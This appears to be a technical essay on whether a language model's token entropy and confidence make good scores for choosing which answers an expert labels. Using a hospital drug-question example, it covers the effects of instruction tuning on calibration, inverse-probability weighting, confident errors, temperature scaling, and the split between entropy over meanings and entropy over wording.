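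Underconfidence here means that the share of a model's solutions reaching its most common answer is lower than the chance that this answer is correct. Suppose that 30 of a model's 50 solutions to a problem reach the correct answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. Its confidence is 60%, but its most common answer is correct. If this happens on nearly every problem, the most common answer is right almost 100% of the time, so 60% is far too low. However, 60% is exactly the chance that someone who reads only one of the 50 solutions gets a correct one. The hospital would see underconfidence only if it collected many answers and used the most common one.

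According to the theory, calibration can break down in this setting because a model that needs to work through a problem can't predict which answer it will reach before it starts. It therefore can't make the adjustment that calibration requires.

The timing of the confidence measurement also matters. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared reasoning models before, during and after their reasoning. A model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it reasoned, but afterwards its confidence was the most useful of those compared for picking out reliable solutions. Training on a teacher model's correct solutions made the confidences of finished solutions overlap, which limited their usefulness. With a form of distillation, another way of learning from a teacher, filtering finished solutions by confidence made results worse. A hospital using a reasoning model would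 therefore need to check calibration at the same point where it reads the score.

### Which stage of training is at fault

Developers usually begin instruction tuning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict example answers, and then train on preferences or rewards. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so if the argument about losses is right, the damage should come from the later training.

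The evidence is mixed. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked the calibration of LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning clearly harmed calibration, and the harm generally grew with each pass through the data. Training on answers generated by an OpenAI model did more harm than training on the same number of answers written by volunteers. Reinforcement learning caused no significant further harm.

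Nakkiran and colleagues found nearly the opposite for Mistral 7B. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but adding DPO to the fine-tuned version made it significantly miscalibrated.

A difference in training method between the studies may explain why the 2023 reinforcement learning looked harmless. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. They had already found that supervised fine-tuning with LoRA did much less harm than ordinary fine-tuning, so LoRA may also have protected the model during reinforcement learning. Their result is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning that changes all the weights.

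The harm from supervised fine-tuning is also compatible with the theory, which says that a loss that rewards accurate probabilities should calibrate a model only on text like its training data, and only until it begins to overfit. Zhu and colleagues trained models on a small set of instructions for three passes and tested them on encyclopedia text, general text and exam questions. On the exam questions, the model trained on volunteers' answers was better calibrated than the base model after one pass, but its calibration then worsened rapidly.

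Supervised fine-tuning on the right data can even make a model's confidence more reliable. Xie and colleagues took a Qwen3 4B model already trained with reinforcement learning and fine-tuned it on seven tasks. Average ECE on those tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. More reinforcement learning or DPO on the same data made its confidence less reliable. For the maths and trivia questions, they trained the model on its own correct solutions, because training on the original maths solutions lowered its maths accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%. This fine-tuning needs labels from the target task, however, and the hospital has few of them.

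Preference and reward training is the more likely source of overconfidence in current models, but supervised training on narrow data or with too many passes can also cause it. The hospital therefore can't predict how well calibrated its model will be from the name of the training method.

### How far entropy falls

Yang and colleagues measured the drop in entropy using the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

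$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\,H(\text{answer})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens. The branching factor can be read as the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same average entropy. The earlier three-token example, with an average entropy of 0.358 nats, has a branching factor of 1.43.

They compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on tasks that included exam questions, news writing and stories. Tuning typically divided the branching factor by 2 to 5, which lowers average entropy by 0.69 to 1.61 nats. The drop was largest at the start of answers, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2, and entropy from 2.48 to 0.18 nats. The gap was generally smaller in OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

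The size of the drop depends heavily on the task and settings. On science and maths exam questions with worked reasoning, at a temperature of 0.6, Llama 3 70B had a branching factor of 1.31 before tuning and 1.28 after (0.27 and 0.25 nats). The low temperature reduces entropy both before and after tuning, which limits how large the drop can be.

Tuned models may have low entropy partly because they start their answers in standard ways. Yang and colleagues had the base version of Llama 3 70B write answers, with a small tuned model supplying the next word whenever the base model was very unsure of it. Most of the supplied words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. This suggests that even a base model can write with low entropy once it has an assistant-style opening. A first-token score is likely to be affected most, because an opening such as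 "Sure" has little to do with whether the answer is right.

Entropy also tends to fall as an answer goes on, in both base and tuned models. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters. A long answer can therefore have lower average entropy than a short one for reasons unrelated to difficulty, so dividing by the number of tokens doesn't fully remove the effect of length.

Supervised fine-tuning often contributes more to the fall in entropy than to overconfidence. In one series of models that Yang and colleagues tested on story writing, it reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO then reduced it only to 2.17. In OLMo 2, the stage with the larger effect depended on model size. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 14.9% and 25.6% in the 13-billion-parameter model. A story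 has no correct answer, so these reductions don't necessarily involve overconfidence. The example answers may have taught the models a narrower style.

Some loss of entropy is clearly a mistake, though. A model asked for a random digit should have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, however much it knows. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, gave 15 tasks of this kind to OLMo 2 7B and Tulu 3 8B at each stage of training, with 100 different openings for the answer. The base models favoured different numbers depending on the opening. After supervised fine-tuning, the models favoured much the same numbers whatever the opening, and these preferences matched a distribution the base model had already produced for one of the openings. DPO and reinforcement learning mostly concentrated the probability further on the same numbers.

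### Where the entropy is in reasoning text

An average can also hide how unevenly entropy is spread within an answer. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3 8B generated while reasoning through problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. About 51% of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, while 20% had more than 0.672 nats.

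The lowest-entropy half of the tokens adds at most about 0.005 nats to the average entropy, while the highest-entropy fifth adds at least 0.134. A token-averaged score for this kind of text therefore mostly reflects how many high-entropy tokens it contains and how high their entropy is.

High-entropy tokens are often words that connect or redirect the reasoning, such as "however", "suppose" and "because". Low-entropy tokens tend to finish a word, a piece of code or a mathematical expression. Wang and colleagues found that the high-entropy positions matter for getting the right answer, since lowering the temperature only there hurt results much more than lowering it everywhere else. But choosing between "however" and "suppose" only determines how the reasoning continues, and either word may lead to the same answer.

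Reinforcement learning mostly preserved which positions had high entropy. Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 14B base model with rewards for correct answers and compared the top fifth of positions by entropy before and after training. About 87% of the positions were the same, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Training mainly changed how high the entropy was at those positions. These results are for competition maths, and the pattern may well be different in answers to drug questions.

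### A lower average is not always a narrower spread

For choosing which examples to label, the average entropy matters less than how much the scores differ between questions. Instruction tuning does not necessarily reduce both.

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) compared Pythia, a family of base models, with Dolly, a family of Pythia models fine-tuned on example instructions and answers. The models sorted over 18,000 sentences based on medical abstracts by the type of causal claim each made. With four possible answers, the maximum entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. At 7 billion parameters, average entropy fell from 1.32 nats in Pythia to 0.92 in Dolly, and ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.36. Accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. Dolly's developers used no preference or reward training, so this is another case of supervised fine-tuning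 causing overconfidence by itself.

However, the standard deviation of the entropy across sentences rose from 0.06 to 0.19 nats. At 12 billion parameters, the average fell further, from 1.32 to 0.53, and the standard deviation rose from 0.07 to 0.28. Pythia's scores had little room to differ because nearly all of them were just below the maximum, and tuning moved them into the middle of the range.

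A model that starts in the middle of the range and ends near zero could show the opposite, with its scores squeezed together at the bottom. The branching factors are averages over whole sets of prompts, so they can't show which of these happens to the hospital's model. To find out, the hospital would have to score its own 10,000 questions and look at the distribution of the scores.

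## What low and narrow scores do to the selection

If instruction tuning halved the entropy of every answer in the hospital's pool, the selection would stay the same. That holds for proportional sampling as well as top-k, because each score would halve along with the total. The selection suffers only when tuning lowers some scores by a larger factor than others.

Tuning sometimes lowers all the scores almost uniformly. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) compares the base and tuned versions of OpenCoder, a model that writes programs, on 378 short Python tasks. Tuning lowered the average entropy of failing programs from 0.475 to 0.240, and that of passing programs by a comparable amount. The AUROC of entropy was 0.49 before tuning and 0.52 after, a difference within the margin of error, so entropy barely separated failing programs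 from passing ones in either version. A second model, DeepSeek-Coder, also became more certain of its failing programs, yet its AUROC rose from 0.44 to 0.57.

### Top-k selection

Narrow scores hurt top-k through noise and ties.

Suppose 200 answers in a pool of 1,000 are wrong, and wrong answers have 0.2 nats more entropy than right ones on average. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, the 100 highest scores include about 88 wrong answers, while a random 100 would include about 20. Dividing every score by ten shrinks both the gap between the groups and the standard deviation, so top-k still selects about 88 wrong answers. But if only the gap shrinks to 0.02 nats, top-k selects about 26.

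Some of the scatter in the scores comes from differences in answer length and from chance in which answer is sampled. This scatter has little to do with the model's confidence in the facts, so it may not shrink when that confidence rises.

Ties matter only when the cut-off falls among them. If 600 of the 1,000 answers score exactly zero, the hospital can still choose its 100 from the other 400. If 950 score zero, it can choose only 50 by score and must pick the other 50 at random. Exact ties are rare when the hospital averages full entropies over many tokens, but common when scores are based on a few samples. Liu and colleagues scored questions by how much the meaning of ten sampled answers varied, and so many scored zero that they put those questions in a separate group.

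### Inverse-probability weights

With proportional sampling, the hospital has to correct for having drawn some questions more readily than others. Let $N$ be the number of questions in the pool, $M$ the number of labels, and $q_i$ the probability of drawing question $i$ on any one draw. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on that question, here 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average loss over the pool, $R$, is the error rate that the hospital wants to know. Its estimate is

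$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\ell_{i_m}}{N q_{i_m}}$$

where $i_m$ is the question drawn at step $m$. Dividing by $Nq_i$ is called inverse-probability weighting. Under uniform sampling $q_i = 1/N$, so every weight is 1.

The estimate is right on average because $q_i$ cancels. Question $i$ comes up with probability $q_i$ and then contributes $\ell_i/(Nq_i)$, so each draw contributes $\sum_i \ell_i/N = R$ in expectation. This works for any scores, good or bad, as long as every wrong answer has some chance of selection. Bad scores show up in the variance instead:

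$$\text{Var}(\hat{R}) = \frac{1}{M}\left[\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\ell_i^2}{q_i} - R^2\right]$$

The formula assumes that the hospital puts each question back in the pool after drawing it. In practice the hospital would have no reason to label a question twice, and the LURE estimator that Kossen and colleagues use adjusts the weights for sampling without replacement. For 100 labels from a pool of 1,000, uniform sampling without replacement has about 10% less variance than the formula gives, so the approximation is good enough for comparing scores.

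Each wrong answer adds $1/q_i$ to the sum, so a wrong answer with a very small chance of selection adds a lot. Right answers add nothing, and drawing them only uses up labels. Sampling in exact proportion to the loss would draw only wrong answers and reduce the variance to zero, but the hospital would need all the labels to do it.

### Four sets of scores for the same pool

The table applies the formula to the pool of 1,000 answers with 200 errors. The last column gives the number of uniformly sampled labels needed to match the precision of 100 labels chosen with the scores.

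| Scores | Variance × M | Standard error, 100 labels | Equivalent uniform labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal (uniform sampling) | 0.160 | 4.0 points | 100 |
| Errors 3, correct answers 1 | 0.053 | 2.3 points | 300 |
| Errors 1.1, correct answers 1 | 0.145 | 3.8 points | 110 |
| 180 errors 3, 20 errors 0.05, correct answers 1 | 0.577 | 7.6 points | 28 |

In the second row, the scores add up to 200 × 3 + 800 × 1 = 1,400, so each error is selected with probability 3/1,400. Summing the inverse of this probability over the 200 errors gives 200 × 1,400/3, or 93,333. Dividing by $N^2$ gives 0.093, and subtracting $R^2 = 0.04$ leaves 0.053.

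The second and third rows rank the answers equally well, with every error above every correct answer, so top-k would find 100 errors in either case. Proportional sampling gives the precision of three times as many uniformly sampled labels in one case and 1.1 times as many in the other. In general, if all errors have one score and all correct answers have another, and the errors' score is $r$ times the correct answers' score, the variance under proportional sampling is $R(1-R)/(rM)$, which is the uniform variance divided by $r$.

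So the selection depends on the ratio between scores, and scores of 0.03 and 0.01 work as well as 3 and 1. Adding the same amount to every score changes the result. For example, adding 9 turns 3 and 1 into 12 and 10, which lowers the ratio from 3 to 1.2 and removes nearly all the benefit.

The hospital could widen bunched scores itself by raising them to a power. With scores of 1.1 and 1, a power of 11.5 brings the ratio back to about 3. But this also magnifies any noise in the scores. If half the pool scored 3 and half scored 1 regardless of which answers were wrong, the variance would be 0.227/M, or 42% more than with uniform sampling. Leaving the scores bunched loses much of the method's benefit, but it also limits the harm when the scores are unrelated to errors.

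### How wide the scores should be

Real scores do not separate right from wrong answers perfectly. At best they identify groups of questions with different error rates. The ideal ratio between the groups' sampling probabilities is then narrower than the ratio between their error rates. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, recommend sampling in proportion to the square root of the expected squared loss. When the loss is 0 or 1, this is the square root of the probability of an error.

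In the hospital's original pool, half the questions had an error rate of 50% and the other half had an error rate of 20%. These rates differ by a factor of 2.5, so the ideal ratio is $\sqrt{2.5}$, or 1.58. With 100 labels, this gives a standard error of 4.6 points, compared with 4.8 for uniform sampling. Even ideal scores reduce the standard error only slightly here, because many errors are in the group that looks safer.

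Sampling in proportion to the error rates themselves, with a ratio of 2.5, gives 4.8 points, no gain over uniform sampling. This holds for any set of error rates. If question $i$ has an error probability of $p_i$ and the hospital sets $q_i = p_i/(NR)$, then each expected term $p_i/q_i$ in the sum equals $NR$, and the bracket is $R - R^2$, the same as for uniform sampling. Even a hospital that knew every question's true chance of error would therefore do no better than random selection if it used those chances directly as its scores.

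### When a few confident errors dominate

The scores in the table's last row differ from those in the second row only for 20 errors (2% of the pool), which the model made with almost no entropy. The resulting variance is 3.6 times that of uniform sampling, and those 20 errors account for 87% of the sum in the formula.

The hospital would usually see nothing wrong, because there is a 93% chance that a sample of 100 contains none of the 20. The estimate then centres on 18%, slightly below the true 20%, and the standard error calculated from the sample would be only 2.2 points. In the other 7% of cases, the sample usually contains one of the 20. That one has a weight of about 27, so it adds about 27 percentage points to the estimate, and the hospital reports an error rate of around 45%.

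Scores above 0.05 can also do harm. In this pool, the advantage over uniform sampling disappears once the 20 errors score below about 0.225, a bit under a quarter of a correct answer's score.

Such errors affect top-k much less. It would never send those 20 questions to the pharmacist, so anyone using it to find mistakes would miss a tenth of them, but it would still fill its batch of 100 with other errors.

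Berrada and colleagues estimated the loss of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on labelling film reviews as positive or negative. They used the same model with the same prompt as the surrogate, so the acquisition score was the model's own entropy. The median squared error of their estimate was 1.1 times that of uniform sampling after 50 labels from a pool of 10,000, and 3.4 times after 400.

The cause was 136 reviews for which the model gave the recorded label a probability below 5%. They made up 1.4% of the pool but at least 27% of the total loss, based on the losses that Berrada and colleagues report. The problem disappeared when the researchers removed them. Of the 136, 67% turned out to have the wrong label, so the model had mostly been right. Labelling errors can therefore distort the estimate as much as an overconfident model can. Using the 7-billion-parameter version as the surrogate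 avoided the failure and gave an error slightly below that of uniform sampling.

Kossen and colleagues had seen something similar with image classifiers. When they trained a standard network on only 250 pictures of clothing, sampling by the network's entropy gave worse estimates than uniform sampling. In a larger classifier, entropy understated the loss on some images by orders of magnitude. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks caught most of these mistakes, because the networks did not all make the same ones.

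Liu and colleagues attribute their failure with language models to large weights. Their surrogate sometimes gave a low score to a question that the target was unsure about, and replacing token-level entropy with a score based on meaning did not help. The evidence that large weights caused the failure is indirect. Their estimates improved when they sampled uniformly within groups of similarly scored questions, which gives every question in a group the same weight.

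A score that is merely uninformative usually does less harm. Berrada and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter surrogate model that was close to guessing on exam questions, and their estimates were about as accurate as with uniform sampling.

### Keeping the weights under control

The standard protection is to set a minimum probability for every question. Berrada and colleagues raise every probability to at least a tenth of the uniform one. In the table's last row, this would cut the variance from 0.577/M to about 0.241/M, still 50% higher than under uniform sampling. Their failure on film reviews happened with this minimum in place.

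Another option is to draw some of the questions uniformly. If a tenth of the draws are uniform, the variance in the last row falls to 0.195/M. If half are, it falls to 0.110/M, about a third lower than under uniform sampling. But when the scores are good, making half the draws uniform increases the variance, from 0.053/M to 0.087/M in the second row.

Mixing also limits how bad the result can be. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues prove that if no question's probability ever falls below $\beta/N$, the variance is at most

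$$\frac{1}{\beta M}\cdot\frac{N}{N-M+1}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i^2$$

If half the draws are uniform, $\beta$ is 0.5, and the variance for 100 labels from the example pool cannot exceed 0.444/M, whatever the scores are.

In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use data to choose the mix of uniform and uncertainty-based sampling. They study a related problem, in which a model predicts every label and a few real labels correct its mistakes. The variance again contains the squared error divided by the sampling probability. In one test, they estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from a post-election survey, using a model deliberately trained on little data. Sampling where the model was uncertain gave noisier estimates than uniform sampling, because some sampling probabilities were extreme. Their method estimates the model's error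 on each example, finds the mix with the lowest predicted variance, and shifts it towards uniform sampling to allow for mistakes in those estimates. It did better than both uniform and uncertainty-based sampling. The method is guaranteed to be no worse than uniform sampling only when the sample is large and the error estimates are good, and a hospital with 100 labels may meet neither condition.

### How common confident errors are

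In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on trivia questions that models knew the answers to. They took questions that a model consistently got right when asked plainly, asked them again after an unrelated introduction, such as a child describing a school project, and collected the new mistakes. They set the certainty threshold to misclassify as few answers as possible, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the mistakes counted as certain, depending on the model and the measure of certainty.

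That range overstates the danger to proportional sampling, because the threshold was sometimes low. For the base version of Mistral 7B, it was a first-token probability of 0.5. About 20% of that version's mistakes exceeded the threshold, but an answer just above 0.5 still has plenty of entropy. The tuned version is more worrying, because about 20% of its mistakes had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

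*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a later study with the same lead author, reports that 9% to 43% of errors are confident. It uses closely related methods and two of the same question sets, so it adds little independent evidence. Both studies' figures also leave out questions the model never knew how to answer, which may well be the more common kind in a specialist field like drug interactions.

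In *Generative Active Testing*, Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) aim their method at answers with a confidence of at least 0.7, because in that range a model's own uncertainty often fails to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Evidence from programming covers all failures, whether or not the model had the relevant knowledge. Rathnasuriya and Yang ran four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of short tasks and found that the average entropies of passing and failing programs overlapped heavily, with AUROC between 0.52 and 0.64. The entropies of each program's least certain tokens didn't reliably separate passes from failures either, so averaging over many easy tokens doesn't fully explain the overlap.

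On a harder set of 1,140 tasks, two of the models had lower entropy on their failures than on their successes. CodeLlama passed 6.5% of these tasks and Qwen2.5-Coder passed 8.2%. Neither model had any passes among its 114 lowest-entropy programs, though about seven for CodeLlama and nine for Qwen2.5-Coder would be expected if entropy were unrelated to success. When errors tend to have lower scores than correct answers, the ratio $r$ is below 1, and proportional sampling is worse than uniform even without extreme weights. Larger models may behave differently, but it is unsafe to assume that higher entropy means an error is more likely.

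### Temperature scaling

The most common repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which means fitting a temperature $T$ on labelled examples so that the model's probabilities match its accuracy. An overconfident model needs a $T$ above 1. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that $T = 2.5$ largely fixed the calibration of a model trained on human feedback, on three evaluations. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that a single temperature could not repair.

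For a choice between two options, temperature scaling cannot improve the ranking. The entropy depends only on the gap $d$ between the two raw scores, and it falls as the gap grows. Scaling replaces $d$ with $d/T$ for every question, so the order of the questions, the AUROC and the top-k selection all stay the same.

The ratios do change, which matters for proportional sampling. Suppose the hospital's questions are all yes-or-no questions, and the model gives half its answers a probability of 99% and the other half 95%, with error rates of 20% and 50% as before. The entropies are 0.056 and 0.199 nats, a ratio of 3.5. With 100 labels, proportional sampling then has a standard error of 5.1 points, which is worse than the 4.8 of uniform sampling. Temperature scaling with $T = 2.5$ raises the entropies to 0.400 and 0.546 nats and narrows their ratio to 1.4. The narrower scores are better in this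 case because their ratio is close to the ideal 1.58, and the standard error falls to 4.6 points.

No single temperature would calibrate this model, though. $T$ would have to be 3.3 to turn 99% into the correct 80%, and infinite to turn 95% into 50%.

With more than two options, changing $T$ can change the order of the questions. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between two of three options on one question, and gives the three options 80%, 10% and 10% on another. The entropies are 0.693 and 0.639 nats, so the first question ranks higher. At $T = 2$ the first entropy is still 0.693, because the two options stay equal and the third stays at zero, but the second rises to 0.966, so the second question ranks higher. This swap helps only if the model's answer to the second question is more likely to be wrong, and fitting $T$ for calibration does not ensure this.

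For whole answers, the temperature change that improves the ranking can be the opposite of the one that improves calibration. Of the two made-up 40-token answers described earlier, one had a single doubtful dose and the other had slight doubt at every token. At $T = 1$ their average entropies are 0.027 and 0.050 nats, so the answer with the doubtful dose ranks lower. If the model is choosing between two tokens at each position, the averages at $T = 0.5$ are 0.017 and 0.001, and the answer with the doubtful dose ranks first. Lowering the temperature nearly removes the slight doubts but doesn't change the even split at the dose. It would also make an overconfident model's probabilities more extreme.

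Rathnasuriya and Yang tested how much recalibration adds when the underlying scores overlap. They used 80% of the programs to fit a logistic curve from each model's average token probability to the chance that a program passed, then tested the curve on the rest. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). For CodeLlama on the harder tasks, recalibration lowered the score from 0.856 to 0.061, but predicting the overall pass rate for every program would have come within about 0.1% of that result. The recalibrated probabilities were nearly the same for every program, so a hospital that sampled in proportion to probabilities like these would sample almost uniformly, after paying for several hundred labels to fit the curve.

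## How rewording raises entropy when the meaning is fixed

The hospital wants to spend the pharmacist's time on questions where the model is uncertain about the facts, but token-level entropy also rises when the model splits probability between two phrasings of the same fact. This was the main objection to token-based scores that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) raised in *Semantic Uncertainty*. In their example, a model is uncertain whether to write "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital". Its entropy can be as high as if it were uncertain between two cities, even though both sentences name the same capital.

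### Splitting the entropy in two

Suppose every answer has exactly one meaning. The probability of an answer is then the probability of its meaning times the probability of that wording given the meaning. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over all the answers the model could write gives

$$H(\text{answer}) = H(\text{meaning}) + \sum_m p(m)\,H(\text{wording} \mid m)$$

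The first term, called semantic entropy, is the entropy over meanings, where each meaning's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings. The second term is the entropy that remains once the meaning is fixed, averaged over meanings and weighted by their probabilities. Neither term can be negative, so rewording can only add to the entropy.

In another example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy of the answers is 0.943 nats. The two Paris answers mean the same thing and have a total probability of 0.9, so the entropy of the meanings is only 0.325 nats. The other 0.618 nats come from differences in wording. If "Rome" replaces "It's Paris", the entropy of the answers is still 0.943 nats, but all of it comes from differences in meaning.

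The split between meaning and wording depends on which answers the hospital treats as equivalent. In the earlier tablet example, the model answered "Fasting" half the time and "With breakfast" or "With dinner" a quarter of the time each, which gives an entropy of 1.040 nats. If it matters which meal the patient takes the tablet with, all of that entropy comes from differences in meaning. If it only matters whether the patient has eaten, the last two answers are equivalent, so meaning accounts for 0.693 nats and wording for the other 0.347.

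The assumption that each answer has one meaning can also fail. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, acknowledge that an answer might fit several meanings, but they assume a single one, as Kuhn and colleagues do. Without the assumption, the formula needs a third term:

$$H(\text{answer}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{wording} \mid \text{meaning}) - H(\text{meaning} \mid \text{answer})$$

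The last term is the doubt about the meaning that remains after reading the answer. Suppose the model always writes "Use with caution", which is equally likely to mean permission or a warning. The entropy of the answers is zero, but the entropy of the meanings is 0.693 nats. So when answers are vague, any score based on the model's tokens can fail to measure this doubt.

### A settled question can outrank a doubtful one

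Suppose question A is whether a patient on warfarin can take ibuprofen. The model puts all its probability on no, split equally among eight phrasings. Each starts with "Avoid" or "Skip", continues with "ibuprofen" or "Advil", then "while" or "when", and ends with "on warfarin". Question B is when to take a tablet, and the model splits its probability equally between "Take it before a meal" and "Take it after a meal". If each word is one token, every answer has five tokens.

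| Score (nats) | Question A, certain of the meaning | Question B, split between two meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of meanings | 0 | 0.693 |
| Sum of token entropies | 2.079 | 0.693 |
| Average | 0.416 | 0.139 |
| Maximum | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| First token | 0.693 | 0 |

Top-k selection by the average would send question A to the pharmacist before question B, and proportional sampling would be three times as likely to draw A as B. Of the other ways to combine token entropies, the sum and the first token also favour A, and the maximum gives a tie.

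Across a pool, the harm to top-k selection depends on how much the wording term varies between questions. In the earlier pool of 1,000 answers with 200 errors, wrong answers scored 0.2 nats higher on average, and top-k found about 88 errors in 100 picks. If those scores reflected only meaning, and wording added an amount unrelated to errors, with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, top-k would find about 41. If wording instead added the same large amount to every score, top-k would be unaffected, but proportional sampling would lose most of its benefit because the ratios between scores would shrink.

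Variation in meaning among a model's answers is only an indirect sign of error. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers to each trivia question from OPT, an early open model from Meta with 30 billion parameters. The ten answers had 1.9 different meanings on average when the model got the question right, and 3.9 when it got it wrong. But some questions have several good answers, such as a request to name a drug that interacts with warfarin. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) argues that such questions can produce answers that differ in meaning without any being inadequate. Conversely, in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) show a small Qwen model whose sampled answers to a maths question agreed on a wrong result, so their entropy over meanings was low.

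### One answer under two names

Rewording can affect the model's answer as well as its score. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability when either would be a correct answer. A wrong answer with only one name can then get more probability than either correct one.

Drug names have this problem too, because paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug. Suppose the model gives "paracetamol" a probability of 0.35, "acetaminophen" 0.25 and "ibuprofen" 0.40. The total probability for paracetamol under either name is 0.60, but a hospital that always takes the most likely answer gets "ibuprofen". The entropy of the three names is 1.081 nats, of which 0.673 comes from uncertainty about the drug and 0.408 from uncertainty about which name to use for it.

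According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), the split can't change a multiple-choice prediction if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the two most likely options. With "paracetamol" and "ibuprofen" as the options, the probability outside them is 0.25 and the gap is 0.05, so the split could change the prediction. Lettered options largely avoid the problem, because the model has to write A or B whatever it would call the drug.

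### Long answers

If an answer can reach only two conclusions, the entropy of its meanings can't exceed 0.693 nats, however long the answer is. The entropy of its wordings can keep growing with length, because each new sentence adds more choices of phrasing.

Suppose the model writes a 500-token explanation that is equally likely to end in "safe" or "unsafe". It can vary its wording at 50 places, with 0.5 nats of entropy at each. Wording contributes 25 nats and the conclusion 0.693, so the conclusion supplies 2.7% of the total. The token-averaged entropy is 0.0514 nats, compared with 0.0500 if the conclusion were certain.

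Two extra places with free wording would add 1 nat of entropy, more than the greatest possible doubt between two conclusions. If the total entropy from wording is normally distributed across questions with a standard deviation of 2.5 nats, the score ranks an undecided answer above a settled one only 58% of the time. Even without this variation, and even if every wrong answer were undecided and every right answer settled, 100 labels chosen by sampling in proportion to the score would be worth only about 103 random ones.

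This example assumes that the hospital cares only about the conclusion. If it also wants the pharmacist to check each dose and side effect in the explanation, uncertainty about those also counts as uncertainty about meaning, and the ceiling is higher.

### What high-entropy tokens do

Real reasoning text has few high-entropy tokens, and researchers disagree about how much those tokens matter. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs Through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) divided tokens into planning and execution. They collected short phrases that recur across many correct solutions, such as "let's try a different approach", and counted every token in those phrases as planning and all others, including arithmetic and formatting, as execution. Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens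 were planning tokens.

Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that most high-entropy tokens vary only in phrasing. Their count doesn't show this, and they base the claim on one solution with the tokens highlighted. Elsewhere they say, more cautiously, that many of these tokens may reflect phrasing or calculation. A choice between two calculations could easily change the answer. Their list of planning phrases is also deliberately incomplete, so the true share of planning tokens may be higher.

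Other papers describe the same kind of token as important. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined the top 0.5% of tokens by entropy in two collections of maths solutions and called them meaningful forks in the reasoning. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) reported that high-entropy tokens in a Qwen maths model, again frequently connectives, often coincided with possible forks. Both papers rely on word clouds, which show the high-entropy words but not whether a different word would have changed the answer.

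*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether entropy identifies the parts of a model's reasoning that matter for its answer. The researchers deleted part of the reasoning and had the model answer from what was left. On competition maths, keeping the highest-entropy sentences preserved less accuracy than keeping random ones in all six models tested. When the researchers selected single tokens, keeping the low-entropy ones helped on maths problems, apparently because those included the digits. So the tokens that carry the content of a calculation can have low entropy.

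High-entropy words may still be more than phrasing, because a word can affect the reasoning when the model writes it and be unnecessary afterwards. If "however" leads the model to do a second calculation, deleting "however" later leaves the result of that calculation in the text. The earlier finding that lowering the temperature at high-entropy positions hurts results also suggests that some of these word choices matter.

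### When a choice of words carries doubt

So it would be wrong to treat all variation in wording as noise. The entropy at each position can itself be split into a part about the final meaning and a part about wording:

$$H_t = I(\text{token}_t;\,\text{meaning}) + H(\text{token}_t \mid \text{meaning})$$

Both terms are calculated given the tokens already written. The first is the mutual information between the next token and the answer's final meaning, which measures how much the token reduces uncertainty about that meaning. If we add up the first terms across an answer's tokens and average over the answers the model could write, we get exactly the entropy of meanings.

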